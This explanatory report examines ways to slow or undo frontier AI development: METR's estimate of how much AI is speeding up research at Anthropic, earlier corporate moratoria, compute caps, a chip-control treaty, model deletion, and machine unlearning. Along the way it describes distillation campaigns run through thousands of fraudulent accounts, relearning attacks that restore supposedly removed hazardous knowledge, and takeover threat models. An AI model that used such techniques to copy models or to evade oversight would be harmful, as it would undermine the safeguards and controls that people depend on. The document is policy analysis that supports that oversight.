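METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It spent 11 weeks, from August to October 2026, reviewing internal data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR takes no payment for this work, though AI companies have given it free use of their models.

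METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, where a computer can grade the result. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative guess that help from AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year. Models could not yet, on their own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

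The central speed-up figure is uncertain. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when the team included other laboratories' models. Progress on messier work could be slower. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of what the team found most informative, so readers cannot check that evidence. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers.

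A doubling of overall progress probably means that researchers themselves are working much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version.) Progress comes from more training compute and from better methods, and AI researchers mainly speed up the methods. Let $s$ be the overall speed-up and $r$ the ratio between the growth that used to come from compute and the growth that used to come from methods. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve faster by a factor of

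$$k = s + (s-1)r$$

With $s = 2$ and $r$ between 0.5 and 1, $k$ is between 2.5 and 3, which matches Cotra's estimate. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so in a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, speeding up methods by a factor of $k$ requires $k^2$ times as much research labour. Allowing for some uncertainty about $k$, Cotra gets a range of roughly four to nine times as much labour, then raises the estimate to about ten because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

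These figures depend heavily on $s$. If the true speed-up is 1.4, the same formula gives a $k$ of 1.6 to 1.8, and only about three times as much labour. Cotra notes that Anthropic staff informally report a twelvefold gain from internal models, which fits the higher estimate. But people are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work. In an experiment that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster when the tools had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved enormously since then, but people may still be no better at judging their own speed.

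METR did not measure the effect of a release pause, and nobody has compared a laboratory that uses its withheld model with one that doesn't. Still, if even the lower estimates are right, a developer can end a release pause further ahead of its rivals than when it started, because its own researchers can use the model and theirs cannot. The developer loses revenue during the pause, but a long one may hurt it less than it seems to. A company that worries mainly about the speed of AI progress should therefore not be very reassured by a release pause.

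Outsiders may also miss much of the progress in the meantime. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that there was one jump with Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that helps to build better AI.) Including recent internal models raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 and makes that argument hard to defend.

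The assessment also tested how well Anthropic judges its own warning signs. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR also thought the public version of Anthropic's August report understated the acceleration.

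Anthropic's policy has a separate threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates progress. In early November, the company told investors that it might "imminently" meet this threshold, while Cotra thought it already had. On 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Meeting the threshold does not currently require a pause by itself. If it did, a disagreement of several months over when it was met could matter a great deal, though one of a few days would not.

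Of the pauses discussed here, only the 14-day wait that Anthropic introduced later that month directly limits the use of a new model to build its successor.

### What made these promises hold or give way

| Case | Stated condition for ending | Assets kept | Length | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, facial recognition | None; presented as a withdrawal | Staff and expertise; no announced deletion of software | About three years | Home Office contract, which IBM says is outside the promise |
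| Amazon, police use of Rekognition | One year at first, then none | The whole service, still on sale to others | Since June 2020 | No announced end; disputed FBI use |
| Microsoft, sales to US police | A national law | The whole service, still on sale to others | Since June 2020 | No announced end |
| Facebook, face recognition | None, but narrow uses left open | Recognition software and users' photos | Just under three years | Return for scam advertisements and account recovery |
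| GPT-2, full model | None; review after six months | Everything | Just under nine months | Release of the full weights |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Better safeguards for models of its class | Everything | About two months | Public release of Fable 5, a model of the same class |

None of the six companies plainly broke the words of its promise, though that may be due as much to the wording as to the companies' restraint. The phrase "general purpose" let IBM bid for a contract that its critics thought it had ruled out, and Amazon's reference to police departments left it unclear whether its promise covered the FBI. Microsoft's "by or for" was better drafting, because it also covers a contractor who runs the service for a police department. A developer pausing an AI model could specify just as clearly whether its own researchers may use the model and whether the pause covers the next model of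 the same class.

A pause also seems to restrain a developer more when someone else has a say in when it ends. OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves when to release their models, and both did so within nine months. Microsoft promised to wait for Congress to act and is still waiting. But Amazon's moratorium has lasted just as long with no condition, so the small value of police sales may explain both cases better than the wording of their promises does. Consent laws with large penalties probably restrained Facebook more than the loss of its templates did.

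These are also famous cases, and companies may have quietly dropped other promises that nobody followed up. At most, they show that a company sometimes keeps a narrow promise for years while holding everything it needs to break it, at least when keeping the promise requires little sacrifice. They are a poor guide to how a developer would behave if its best model were on hold while a competitor sold something similar. Mythos Preview comes closest to that situation, and a model of its class was on public sale after about two months.

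## What becomes of the computing power during a pause

A developer that pauses a model keeps its chips as well as the model's weights, and the pause frees some of the chips for other work. Chips are too expensive to leave idle for long, because unused time can't be recovered and chips lose value as better ones come out. The pause slows research if the developer uses the freed chips to serve customers, but it may slow very little if the developer uses them to look for better training methods.

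### Where the freed chips go

During its August 2026 pause, OpenAI kept smaller training runs going and gave safety jobs priority in the move to its new secure environments. It did not publish how many chips each activity used, so outsiders can't tell whether safety research got a large share of the freed capacity or was only moved sooner.

Some of the capacity went to oversight. OpenAI's new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute it covers, so a fixed number of chips has about five-sixths of its capacity left for the monitored work. Reinforcement learning needs a lot of inference, because a model has to attempt a task before software can reward it, so the monitoring will keep using a substantial amount of computing power. Investigating an incident costs much less than this monitoring. Experts told Fortune that OpenAI probably spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing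 to investigate the attack on Hugging Face.

Delaying a pretraining run may slow AI progress very little if the developer keeps using its chips for other research. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, examines Anthropic's six-week delay of its next pretraining run using a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, a research group. If Anthropic's other research continues, the median estimate is that dangerous capabilities arrive only two or three days later, though Lifland thinks the true delay is slightly longer. In the same model, Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for research would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, if the company kept to it throughout. The forecasts are very uncertain, but the comparison is plausible because researchers can still do a great deal with the chips during the pretraining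 delay, while the 14-day wait keeps them from using one of their best tools.

Two of Lifland's colleagues want companies to move chips away from research deliberately. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company disclose how it divides its compute, and then shift most of what it spends on making models more capable to other uses. They illustrate this with an example company:

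| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Research to make models more capable | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% |
| Safety and other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

About 70% of the freed compute goes to customers, whose payments make the plan easier for a company to accept. But the company could use the extra revenue to buy more chips, which it would still have when the restriction ended. Leaving the freed chips idle would avoid this problem, though a company losing money on them would press harder for an early end to the pause.

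The think tank IFP would let companies go on as before unless they automated AI research to a degree that created severe risks. Policy would then encourage them to move compute and staff to new applications, to safety research, or to making society more resilient.

### The overhang argument

Critics of pauses worry about what they call an overhang. During a pause, factories keep making chips and developers keep buying them, but nobody trains a larger model. When the pause ends, a developer can use all the new chips at once, and the next model may be a much bigger step than usual. Researchers would also have had no intermediate models on which to test their safeguards.

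For a short pause the effect is small. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing about 2.5-fold a year. Over six weeks, that comes to

$$2.5^{6/52} \approx 1.11$$

or about 11% more. After a one-year pause the figure would be 150% more, and after three years nearly 16 times as much, so the argument is far stronger against a long pause than against anything a laboratory did in 2026.

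This estimate is crude because Epoch's figure describes new chips sold worldwide, while a single developer gets its chips in large, irregular batches. The developer's capacity may jump by much more than 11% if a data centre opens during the six weeks, and may barely change otherwise. The estimate also leaves out better training methods. If researchers keep working and cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year, a historical rate discussed below, six weeks of their work is equivalent to about 14% more computing power. Together the two effects come to about 26%.

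The most important omission is what would have happened without the pause. The factories would have made most of those chips anyway, and developers would have trained larger models on them sooner. A developer can't recover the computing time lost while chips sat idle. After a pause, it may therefore take a large step from its last model and still be behind where it would have been. It would end up ahead only if the pause gave it something extra, such as better methods or more money for chips.

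That answers the worry about speed but not the worry about skipping intermediate models. A regulator could address the second worry by raising the permitted size of training runs in stages after the pause, so that nobody used all the new chips at once. Companies might also order fewer chips if they expected a long pause, though strong customer demand could easily keep orders high.

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, objects more broadly that it would be a "blunder" to halt progress and resume later from a worse position. Leicht would rather control the speed of development, slowing it when institutions can't keep up. An American pause could leave the US in a worse position, most obviously if Chinese developers caught up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, reply that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because they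 would have weaker American models to steal or learn from. The US would then lose less of its lead, but a Chinese company with enough chips and good researchers of its own would still gain ground.

### Cap the research or block the model?

There are two proposed ways to slow the whole field. Larsen and Dean propose capping the compute that companies use for AI research. Amodei prefers to block the training or deployment of any model that reaches certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists this among the five principles that Amodei wants in law.

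The preference follows from how Amodei described pacing in September. He wrote that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", but giving companies enough time to make their models safe and outside evaluators enough time to confirm it. A block of this kind ends when the safeguards exist, so a company can shorten it by doing good safety work. Under a cap on research compute, a careful company would have to slow down as much as a careless one.

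Lifland disagrees and thinks a cap is more promising. Blocking models requires somebody to decide whether the safeguards are good enough, and Lifland expects such decisions to remain contentious because the science of risk assessment is so immature. Anthropic's inconclusive tests of biological knowledge support this. Lifland still thinks the government should have the power to block models, since companies can't be trusted to weigh their own risks in the public interest.

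A cap requires someone to decide what counts as research that makes models more capable. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, point out that the simplest rule would count everything an AI company does. They want to exempt some work so that companies can spend compute on safety and outsiders can keep using the models. Because a company could then relabel capabilities research as safety work, they would rather count some harmless projects as capabilities research than miss projects that make models more capable.

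A cap on research's share of compute also weakens as hardware grows. Larsen and Dean suggest a cap of 15%. If their example company cut research from 64% of its compute to 15%, and its total compute then grew 2.5-fold a year, research would be back to its original amount of compute in about 19 months. They estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds better AI, by about a year. They consider that too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to agree on something more durable.

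Amodei also proposes a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to improve later ones. Lifland's modelling suggests this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate caps on research compute as equal to such waits or slightly better, and would ideally have both. A cap slows research immediately, while a limit on which models researchers may use has more effect in the long run.

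### If algorithms drive most of the progress

Figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) make some limits on chips look weak. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that better algorithms have dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. On the same day, his colleague Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took less than $10^{26}$ operations to train, and many took far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A law that restricted only larger training runs would not have covered these models, some of which advanced the frontier.

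Kaplan called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers need chips to test new algorithms, and some ideas show their worth only in large experiments. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes a hypothetical technique that makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient but quadruples the efficiency of a run 100,000 times larger. A laboratory with few chips might try it, see almost no benefit and drop it. AI agents that help with research also need chips, so research labour increasingly depends on compute too.

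A limit on the size of one training run is very different from a limit on all the compute used for research. In a simple model that Cotra used, where labour and experiments matter equally, cutting research compute from 64% to 15% of the total would roughly halve the rate at which methods improve. If AI agents did all the research labour and their chips counted towards the cap, the rate would fall by about three-quarters. Either reduction would slow progress substantially but not stop it. Davidson doubts that the need for large experiments would do much to restrain a software-driven intelligence explosion.

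Limits on results have a similar weakness. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI proposed that laboratories adopt common limits on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. This takes account of better algorithms, because loss falls whether the improvement comes from chips or from methods. But according to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Anthropic is concerned that laboratories would have a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and that they could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train.

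A developer waiting at a limit on pretraining loss could move its chips to reinforcement learning and produce a far more capable model without breaking its promise about pretraining. Lorica notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a scale of general capability, and that much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

### A treaty that would keep the chips

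Governments can also choose whether to keep or destroy hardware. Frontier AI depends on huge numbers of chips from a very narrow supply chain, and *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* identifies this dependence as a significant source of leverage for anyone trying to restrain AI development. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose using that leverage without destroying the chips. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that thinks superintelligence (AI far smarter than people at everything) is likely to cause human extinction if anyone builds it soon.

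Under one plan, the United States and China would lead a coalition that located the world's AI chips, gathered them in monitored data centres and tracked new ones as factories made them. Outside those centres, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. That many H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The monitored chips would mostly run existing AI models, which people could keep using.

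The coalition would prohibit new training runs above $10^{24}$ operations and would have to approve and monitor those between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$. The limit of 16 chips fits these thresholds well. At $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second per chip, a reasonable figure for an H100 in training, 16 chips would take about 18 days to reach the lower threshold and nearly five years to reach the upper one.

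The coalition would also restrict research into better general-purpose training methods, while exempting narrow uses such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues dislike this part of their plan but consider it necessary. By the historical trend they cite, the computation needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a permitted run of $10^{24}$ operations would match one of $10^{26}$ after a little over four years, though a single large discovery could shorten that time. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, few enough for governments to keep track of through interviews and whistleblowers.

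A country that keeps its chips can break the agreement quickly. For example, 100,000 chips at the speed above could complete a run of $10^{26}$ operations in about a month. If the coalition instead dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, Scher and colleagues think a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, giving others much longer to intervene. They chose to let countries keep the chips to preserve the benefits of current AI and make the plan politically possible, and they rely on monitoring and enforcement to detect cheating in time.

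Destroying chips but leaving the factories that make them would be like deleting a model's weights but keeping the data and code to train it again. Destroying chips also does much more collateral damage than deleting weights, because the same chips can run thousands of harmless programs. A government that wanted only to stop one dangerous model would do far better to delete its weights.

The treaty also raises political objections. Monitoring data centres and researchers could help an authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues accept this risk but think it would be worse to let a handful of people control a superintelligence. They also concede that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist, and propose building up to it in stages. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. Lifland wants AI companies to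 pause research before a treaty is negotiated, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and names Scher and colleagues' proposal as a possible model.

The plan's biggest weakness may be its age. Scher and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that governments had to call a halt before anyone trained a dangerous system. Once a model could do catastrophic harm just by running, or could automate much of AI research, governments would need more invasive controls on the use of existing models as well as limits on training. Astra and the models that are speeding up Anthropic's research may already be past that point. A treaty that left those models running on monitored chips might prevent larger ones, but by Scher and colleagues' reasoning, governments would probably also have to decide who could use the existing ones, and for what.

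## Does deletion remove the capability?

A developer that erases a model but keeps its chips can use them to train a similar one. How soon it can do so depends on what else it still has. Deletion orders and safety policies cover only some of those assets.

### What is left after the file is gone

In 2021 the FTC ordered Everalbum, a photo app company, to destroy its face recognition models. The order is a good test because its wording is broad. It covers backups and most checkpoints without naming them, since each is a model built partly from users' faces. It would exclude only checkpoints from before the company added those faces, which is fair because they contain nothing from the unlawful data.

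The order is less thorough about the data. Everalbum could keep active users' photos, but it needed their express consent to train on them again, except for products it offered only outside the United States. The company, which had renamed itself Paravision, had already promised more in 2020, when it announced in *Why We Are Closing the Ever Photo Storage Service* that it would delete every photo and video from the app.

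| What survives the deletion of one weights file | Everalbum order, 2021 | Anthropic's deletion clause, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Backups of the final weights | Covered | Covered on any sensible reading |
| Earlier checkpoints | Covered if training had already used the faces | Not mentioned |
| Models made by training the original further | Covered | Not mentioned |
| Models trained on the original's outputs | Arguable | Not mentioned |
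| Training data | Partly covered | Not mentioned |
| Code and training recipe | Not named; arguable if engineers developed it with the faces | Not mentioned |
| Staff knowledge | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The order against Cambridge Analytica comes closest to covering a recipe, because it named equations as well as algorithms. A company can delete an equation from its files, but the people who worked with it may remember it. The general method was also already public, since academic psychologists had shown in 2013 that Facebook "likes" could predict personality.

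Know-how matters even more for a large language model. Engineers who have trained one know which experiments failed and which settings made the run unstable, and they can use that knowledge without the old weights. Anthropic thought such knowledge valuable enough to redact from METR's assessment. If a few pages of findings are worth hiding from a rival, the employees who produced them must be very valuable to a developer that has just lost a model.

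### How Paravision recovered

Everalbum's later history shows that a company may lose little ability through a deletion. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) regularly ranks face recognition software, so the company's results before and after the order are public.

In March 2020, Paravision's algorithm came second in accuracy on several of NIST's tests with police mugshots, according to Biometric Update's *Paravision joins podium for mugshot and webcam biometric accuracy*. That September, the company released a new model that it said used no data from Ever's users. The FTC announced the settlement the following January. A Paravision representative told Biometric Update that the order "reflects a change that has already taken place" (*FTC declares facial recognition surveillance tech dangerous, warns against federal privacy pre-emption*).

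A few months after the order became final, Paravision was still in NIST's top five and ranked highest among American providers on all six main data sets, according to Biometric Update's *Paravision ranked among top five facial recognition providers in latest NIST test*. Paravision's *Proven accuracy across the product suite* lists the company as fourth worldwide in January 2026 on a test that uses visa and border photos.

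In 2020, Paravision attributed its accuracy to its strength in deep learning, not to Ever's photos. It had an obvious interest in telling customers this, but the rankings are consistent with it. They cannot confirm that the newer models are free of Ever's data, because NIST tests how well software recognises faces, not how the company trained it. But some of Paravision's strength in deep learning came from building its first recogniser for the Ever app and working with users' photos for years, and the order did not take that experience away from its engineers.

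### The cost of building it again

Paravision's models were small compared with modern language models. The main obstacle to rebuilding a large language model is the cost of computing power, which is falling quickly because training methods keep improving.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability score, $C$, and related it to the computation used in training, $F$, and the quality of the training methods, $b$:

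$$C = k \ln F + b$$

The constant $k$ measures how much a model gains from extra computation alone. To estimate it, they compared models of different sizes within the same family, since those share a training recipe. They got an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models, $b$ rose by about 0.297 a year. If $b$ rises by that much and the developer wants the same $C$ as before, it can cut its computation by a factor of

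$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$$

At that rate, other things equal, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $17 million in a year and $3 million in two. The estimate is very uncertain, mostly because $k$ is. Ho and colleagues had only three suitable families, all of them Meta's LLaMA models, and the yearly reduction ranged from nothing to a factor of 50.

| Yearly fall in computation for the same capability | Cost of a $100 million run after one year | After two years |
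|---|---|---|
| None (bottom of the range) | $100 million | $100 million |
| Threefold (an older estimate) | $33 million | $11 million |
| Sixfold (central estimate) | $17 million | $3 million |
| Fiftyfold (top of the range) | $2 million | $40,000 |

The treaty proposal by Scher and colleagues is based on the threefold rate. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also uses it, and adds that each dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing power as it did the year before. Cheaper hardware and a sixfold gain from methods would together bring the two-year cost down to about $1.6 million.

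Progress was slower in the 2010s. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image recogniser from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. At the other extreme, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the rate for 2023 to 2025 at 16- to 60-fold a year for developers catching up with an ability that already exists. A commenter on the paper objected that a few models drive this result, including Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods with enormous computation, so later models easily look efficient by comparison. The objection seems right about the average, but a developer that deletes a wastefully trained model really could rebuild it with much less computation.

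These rates also show how long deletion keeps a capability from somebody who can't afford the original run. If the run cost $C_0$, the other party has a budget of $B$, and costs fall by a factor of $g$ each year, the wait in years is

$$t = \frac{\ln(C_0/B)}{\ln g}$$

On the central estimate, a group with $10 million would have to wait about 15 months to match a $100 million model, and one with $1 million about two and a half years. At the threefold rate, the waits are about two years and just over four. A thief who steals the weights doesn't have to wait at all. Deleting the weights prevents this, and for a dangerous model the delay could be well worth having.

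The developer itself does not face that wait, because it could already afford the first training run. If it keeps its data and recipe, it needs only a free cluster and months of training time. If the data is gone, it also has to collect and filter a new set, which may be quick for public web pages but impossible for private records. Losing the recipe would be worse, but the developer can probably reconstruct most of it while its staff remain.

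The true waits may be longer for outsiders. Ho and colleagues counted only the final training run, so the figures leave out the cost of failed experiments, salaries and data. The best methods are also often secret, and a small group can use an improvement only after somebody publishes or leaks it. On the other hand, a single dangerous skill could become cheap much sooner than a general capability score suggests.

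After deleting a model, a developer would almost always train a new one rather than rebuild the old one exactly, and the new model could probably do everything the deleted one could. So a company that deletes a model but continues its research has postponed the capability until its next model, whether released or internal.

### Copying a model through its answers

Anyone who can ask a model enough questions may be able to avoid much of this computation. In distillation, a developer trains a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs, which gives it some of the stronger model's abilities. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their estimate, partly because the final training run is only part of the computation behind them. The sixfold rate therefore understates how much access to a good model's answers can reduce the computation needed to catch up.

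In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission. By its count, they had more than 16 million exchanges with the model through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might reach in a few weeks. Anthropic warned that the resulting models are unlikely to keep Claude's safeguards.

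Anthropic competes with these companies, so its account is not neutral. But American security agencies later made broader accusations. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), by the NSA, CISA and FBI, names six developers and describes distillation as the core of their strategy. The agencies say the companies have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and therefore spend much less time and money training frontier models.

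If Anthropic deleted one of those Claude models tomorrow, nobody could collect new answers from it, but the distilled models would work as before. The saved answers would also remain, and a developer could use them for training years later. An American deletion order would have little effect on these models and answers. The Everalbum order, for instance, applies to the company, its staff and others acting in concert with it who have received notice. It would not cover a stranger who had copied a model's abilities through a customer account.

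Deletion therefore works much better before a release than afterwards. Outsiders can't distil a model they have never been able to use, and the developer can find and erase its own logs. Anthropic's deletion clause would have been most effective when a model had crossed a danger threshold during training but was not yet on sale.

### Removing part of a model

A company removing one author's books or one dangerous subject from a model usually wants to keep everything else. Researchers have worked on machine unlearning for this purpose since around 2016, at first mainly to help companies comply with the "right to be forgotten" in European data protection law.

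The most reliable method is to remove the unwanted records from the data set and train a new model from scratch. Researchers call this the gold standard and judge other methods against it. It is extremely expensive for a large model, although Ho and colleagues estimate that it gets cheaper every year.

Exact unlearning reduces the cost by planning for deletions in advance. In SISA, a well-known design, the developer splits the training data at random into separate parts, called shards, trains a small model on each, and combines their answers. When somebody asks for a record to be removed, the developer retrains only the small model that learned from it. With 20 shards, removing one record means repeating about 5% of the training. The saving soon disappears if the unwanted records are scattered. With $S$ shards and $n$ records placed at random, the expected share of the training that the developer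 has to repeat is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{S}\right)^n$$

For 20 shards and 50 records, this comes to 92%. A developer could instead put everything from one risky source into a single shard and drop that shard if necessary. But Achille and colleagues, who surveyed these methods for Amazon's cloud business in 2023, warned that a small model trained on such uniform data tends to be biased, and that combining several such models can make the whole system much worse.

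Approximate unlearning starts from the weights of a trained model. The developer either estimates how the unwanted data changed the weights and adjusts them to cancel the effect, or trains the model a little further so that it performs poorly on the unwanted material. This takes little computing power and no advance planning, but at best it gives a statistical assurance that little of the data's influence remains. Achille and colleagues reported that the usual estimates fail for large neural networks.

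| Method in the 2023 survey | What the developer does | When it has to start | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Trains a new model without the data | After the complaint | Cost, and products built on the old model may stop working |
| Approximate unlearning | Adjusts the finished weights | After the complaint | No certainty that the influence is gone |
| Compartmentalisation (such as SISA) | Trains separate models on separate shards | Before training | Weaker models and slower answers |
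| Differential privacy | Adds noise during training, so that no small part of the data has much effect | Before training | Lower quality, and little help if the unlawful share is large |
| Dataset emulation | Trains on synthetic data that imitates the original | Before training | Much lower accuracy |

Dataset emulation greatly reduced accuracy. In a flower-recognition test, a model trained on synthetic pictures was right 52% of the time, compared with 96% for one trained on the real photographs. Achille and colleagues expected the method to improve. They considered differential privacy untested on models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

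A year later, *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* made the more basic criticism that people were using one word, "unlearning", for two different goals. Removal means that the data no longer influences the weights. Suppression means that the model, or a filter around it, stops producing certain outputs. Most unlearning of language models was suppression, which can leave the information in the weights. Suppression would probably not satisfy a law that required a company to remove someone's data.

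Removal has the opposite problem, because a model can produce something it wasn't trained on. The paper's example is CommonCanvas, an image generator that could produce Mickey Mouse even though its training set contained no copyrighted pictures of him, only personal photographs in which the character happened to appear. A model that was never trained on a person's medical records may still infer that person's health from data about similar people. A user can also put the missing facts into a question, and the model may then reason about them as if they had been in its training data.

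Removing specific training data has serious limits as a way to eliminate dangerous knowledge. A developer can remove a particular paper on designing viruses, but a model's ability to reason about biology comes from thousands of harmless sources, and removing enough of them to eliminate the danger might ruin the model for medicine. Exact unlearning methods also have to be part of the original training, so no developer could apply them afterwards to a model like Llama 3 405B.

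### How much comes back after further training

Researchers can test whether a model has lost some knowledge or only stopped showing it. They remove a set of facts, train the model further on some of them, and then ask about the others. If the model can answer correctly again, the other facts must have still been in the weights, because the further training didn't include them. In 2024, Deeb and Roger found that more than 88% of the original accuracy returned when they tested leading removal methods this way, according to *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026). Other researchers found that even further training on an unrelated task could undo the removal by accident.

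More recent results are mostly similar. In *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025), most unlearning methods reduced accuracy on the removed material to below 40%, compared with 35% for guessing. Accuracy rose back above 45% after one pass of training on similar but different material, and to about 50% after five. With the paper's own method, accuracy stayed below 40%.

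*Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) tested three unlearning methods, including its own, on a seven-billion-parameter model and a multiple-choice exam about hazardous biology. Only 200 steps of further training restored nearly all of the model's earlier performance, whichever method was used. The paper's method held up best of the three when the further training used general text, but not when it used related documents.

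In some experiments, researchers train the model again on exactly the material they had removed. These results need more careful interpretation, because a model never trained on the facts would also learn them this way. The fair comparison is with a model retrained from scratch without the facts. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) makes that comparison using facts about fictional authors. Its method slowed relearning more than older methods did, but less than retraining from scratch did, so some trace of the facts probably remained in the weights.

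A model can also pass ordinary tests but do badly after retraining. *BLADE* (2026) reports a method that left almost no sign of the removed facts under normal questioning. It scored 0.010 on a measure of leakage, where lower is better, and the next best method scored 0.615. But it did worse when researchers trained the model on the removed facts again. A regulator who only asked the model questions could easily have concluded that the facts were gone.

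*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) is the best counterexample. After using its method to remove facts on several topics from a model, the researchers tested whether training on other removed material would bring back the facts on three of those topics. The model answered 5% of the questions on the three topics correctly after 200 training steps, and 15% after 1,000. In a separate test, they retrained a model on up to 10 of 20 removed questions about one subject, and it recovered at most one of the other answers.

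The difference may lie partly in what the researchers removed. Relearning one isolated fact gives a model few clues to the others, whereas hazardous biology overlaps with a lot of ordinary biology that the developer wants to keep. If that explanation is right, unlearning will work better for private details than for dangerous skills. It would be good for researchers who did not invent the more durable methods to test them on the biology exam, and on models much larger than those in most of these experiments.

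Weak unlearning can still be useful while the developer controls the weights, because customers who use the model over the internet can't retrain it however they like. If the developer lets them fine-tune it, *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* suggests applying the removal again afterwards, which takes little compute. Someone who had stolen the weights would skip that step.

### After an open release

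People who download an open-weight model would not have to repeat the removal. Developers that want to publish weights safely therefore cannot rely on approximate unlearning alone, or correct a mistake later by deleting the model.

In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published the weights of a language model called WizardLM-2 and withdrew them about a day later, explaining that they had forgotten to carry out a required toxicity test. By then people had downloaded the model, and they soon put copies back online, which the licence allowed. Microsoft had also announced a 70-billion-parameter version but had not yet posted its weights, so it could still withhold them, and it does not appear to have released them since.

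Asking people to delete their copies would not have worked much better. Suppose 1,000 people each have a copy, and each is 99% likely to delete it, independently of the others. The chance that every copy disappears is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 1 in 23,000, and one remaining copy is enough to supply everyone again.

Withdrawing a model makes it harder to find, removes the developer's endorsement, and keeps new versions from appearing under its name. A court could also forbid businesses to use the model, and most would obey. But someone who wanted it for a criminal purpose could still get it.

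Open releases also shorten the delay that other developers achieve by deleting their own models. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports researchers' view that China's embrace of such models is closing the gap with the United States. If a comparable open-weight model appears six months after a developer deletes a dangerous one, the deletion has delayed access to that capability by six months at most, however expensive the deleted model would be to retrain.

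### Removing an unlawful gain

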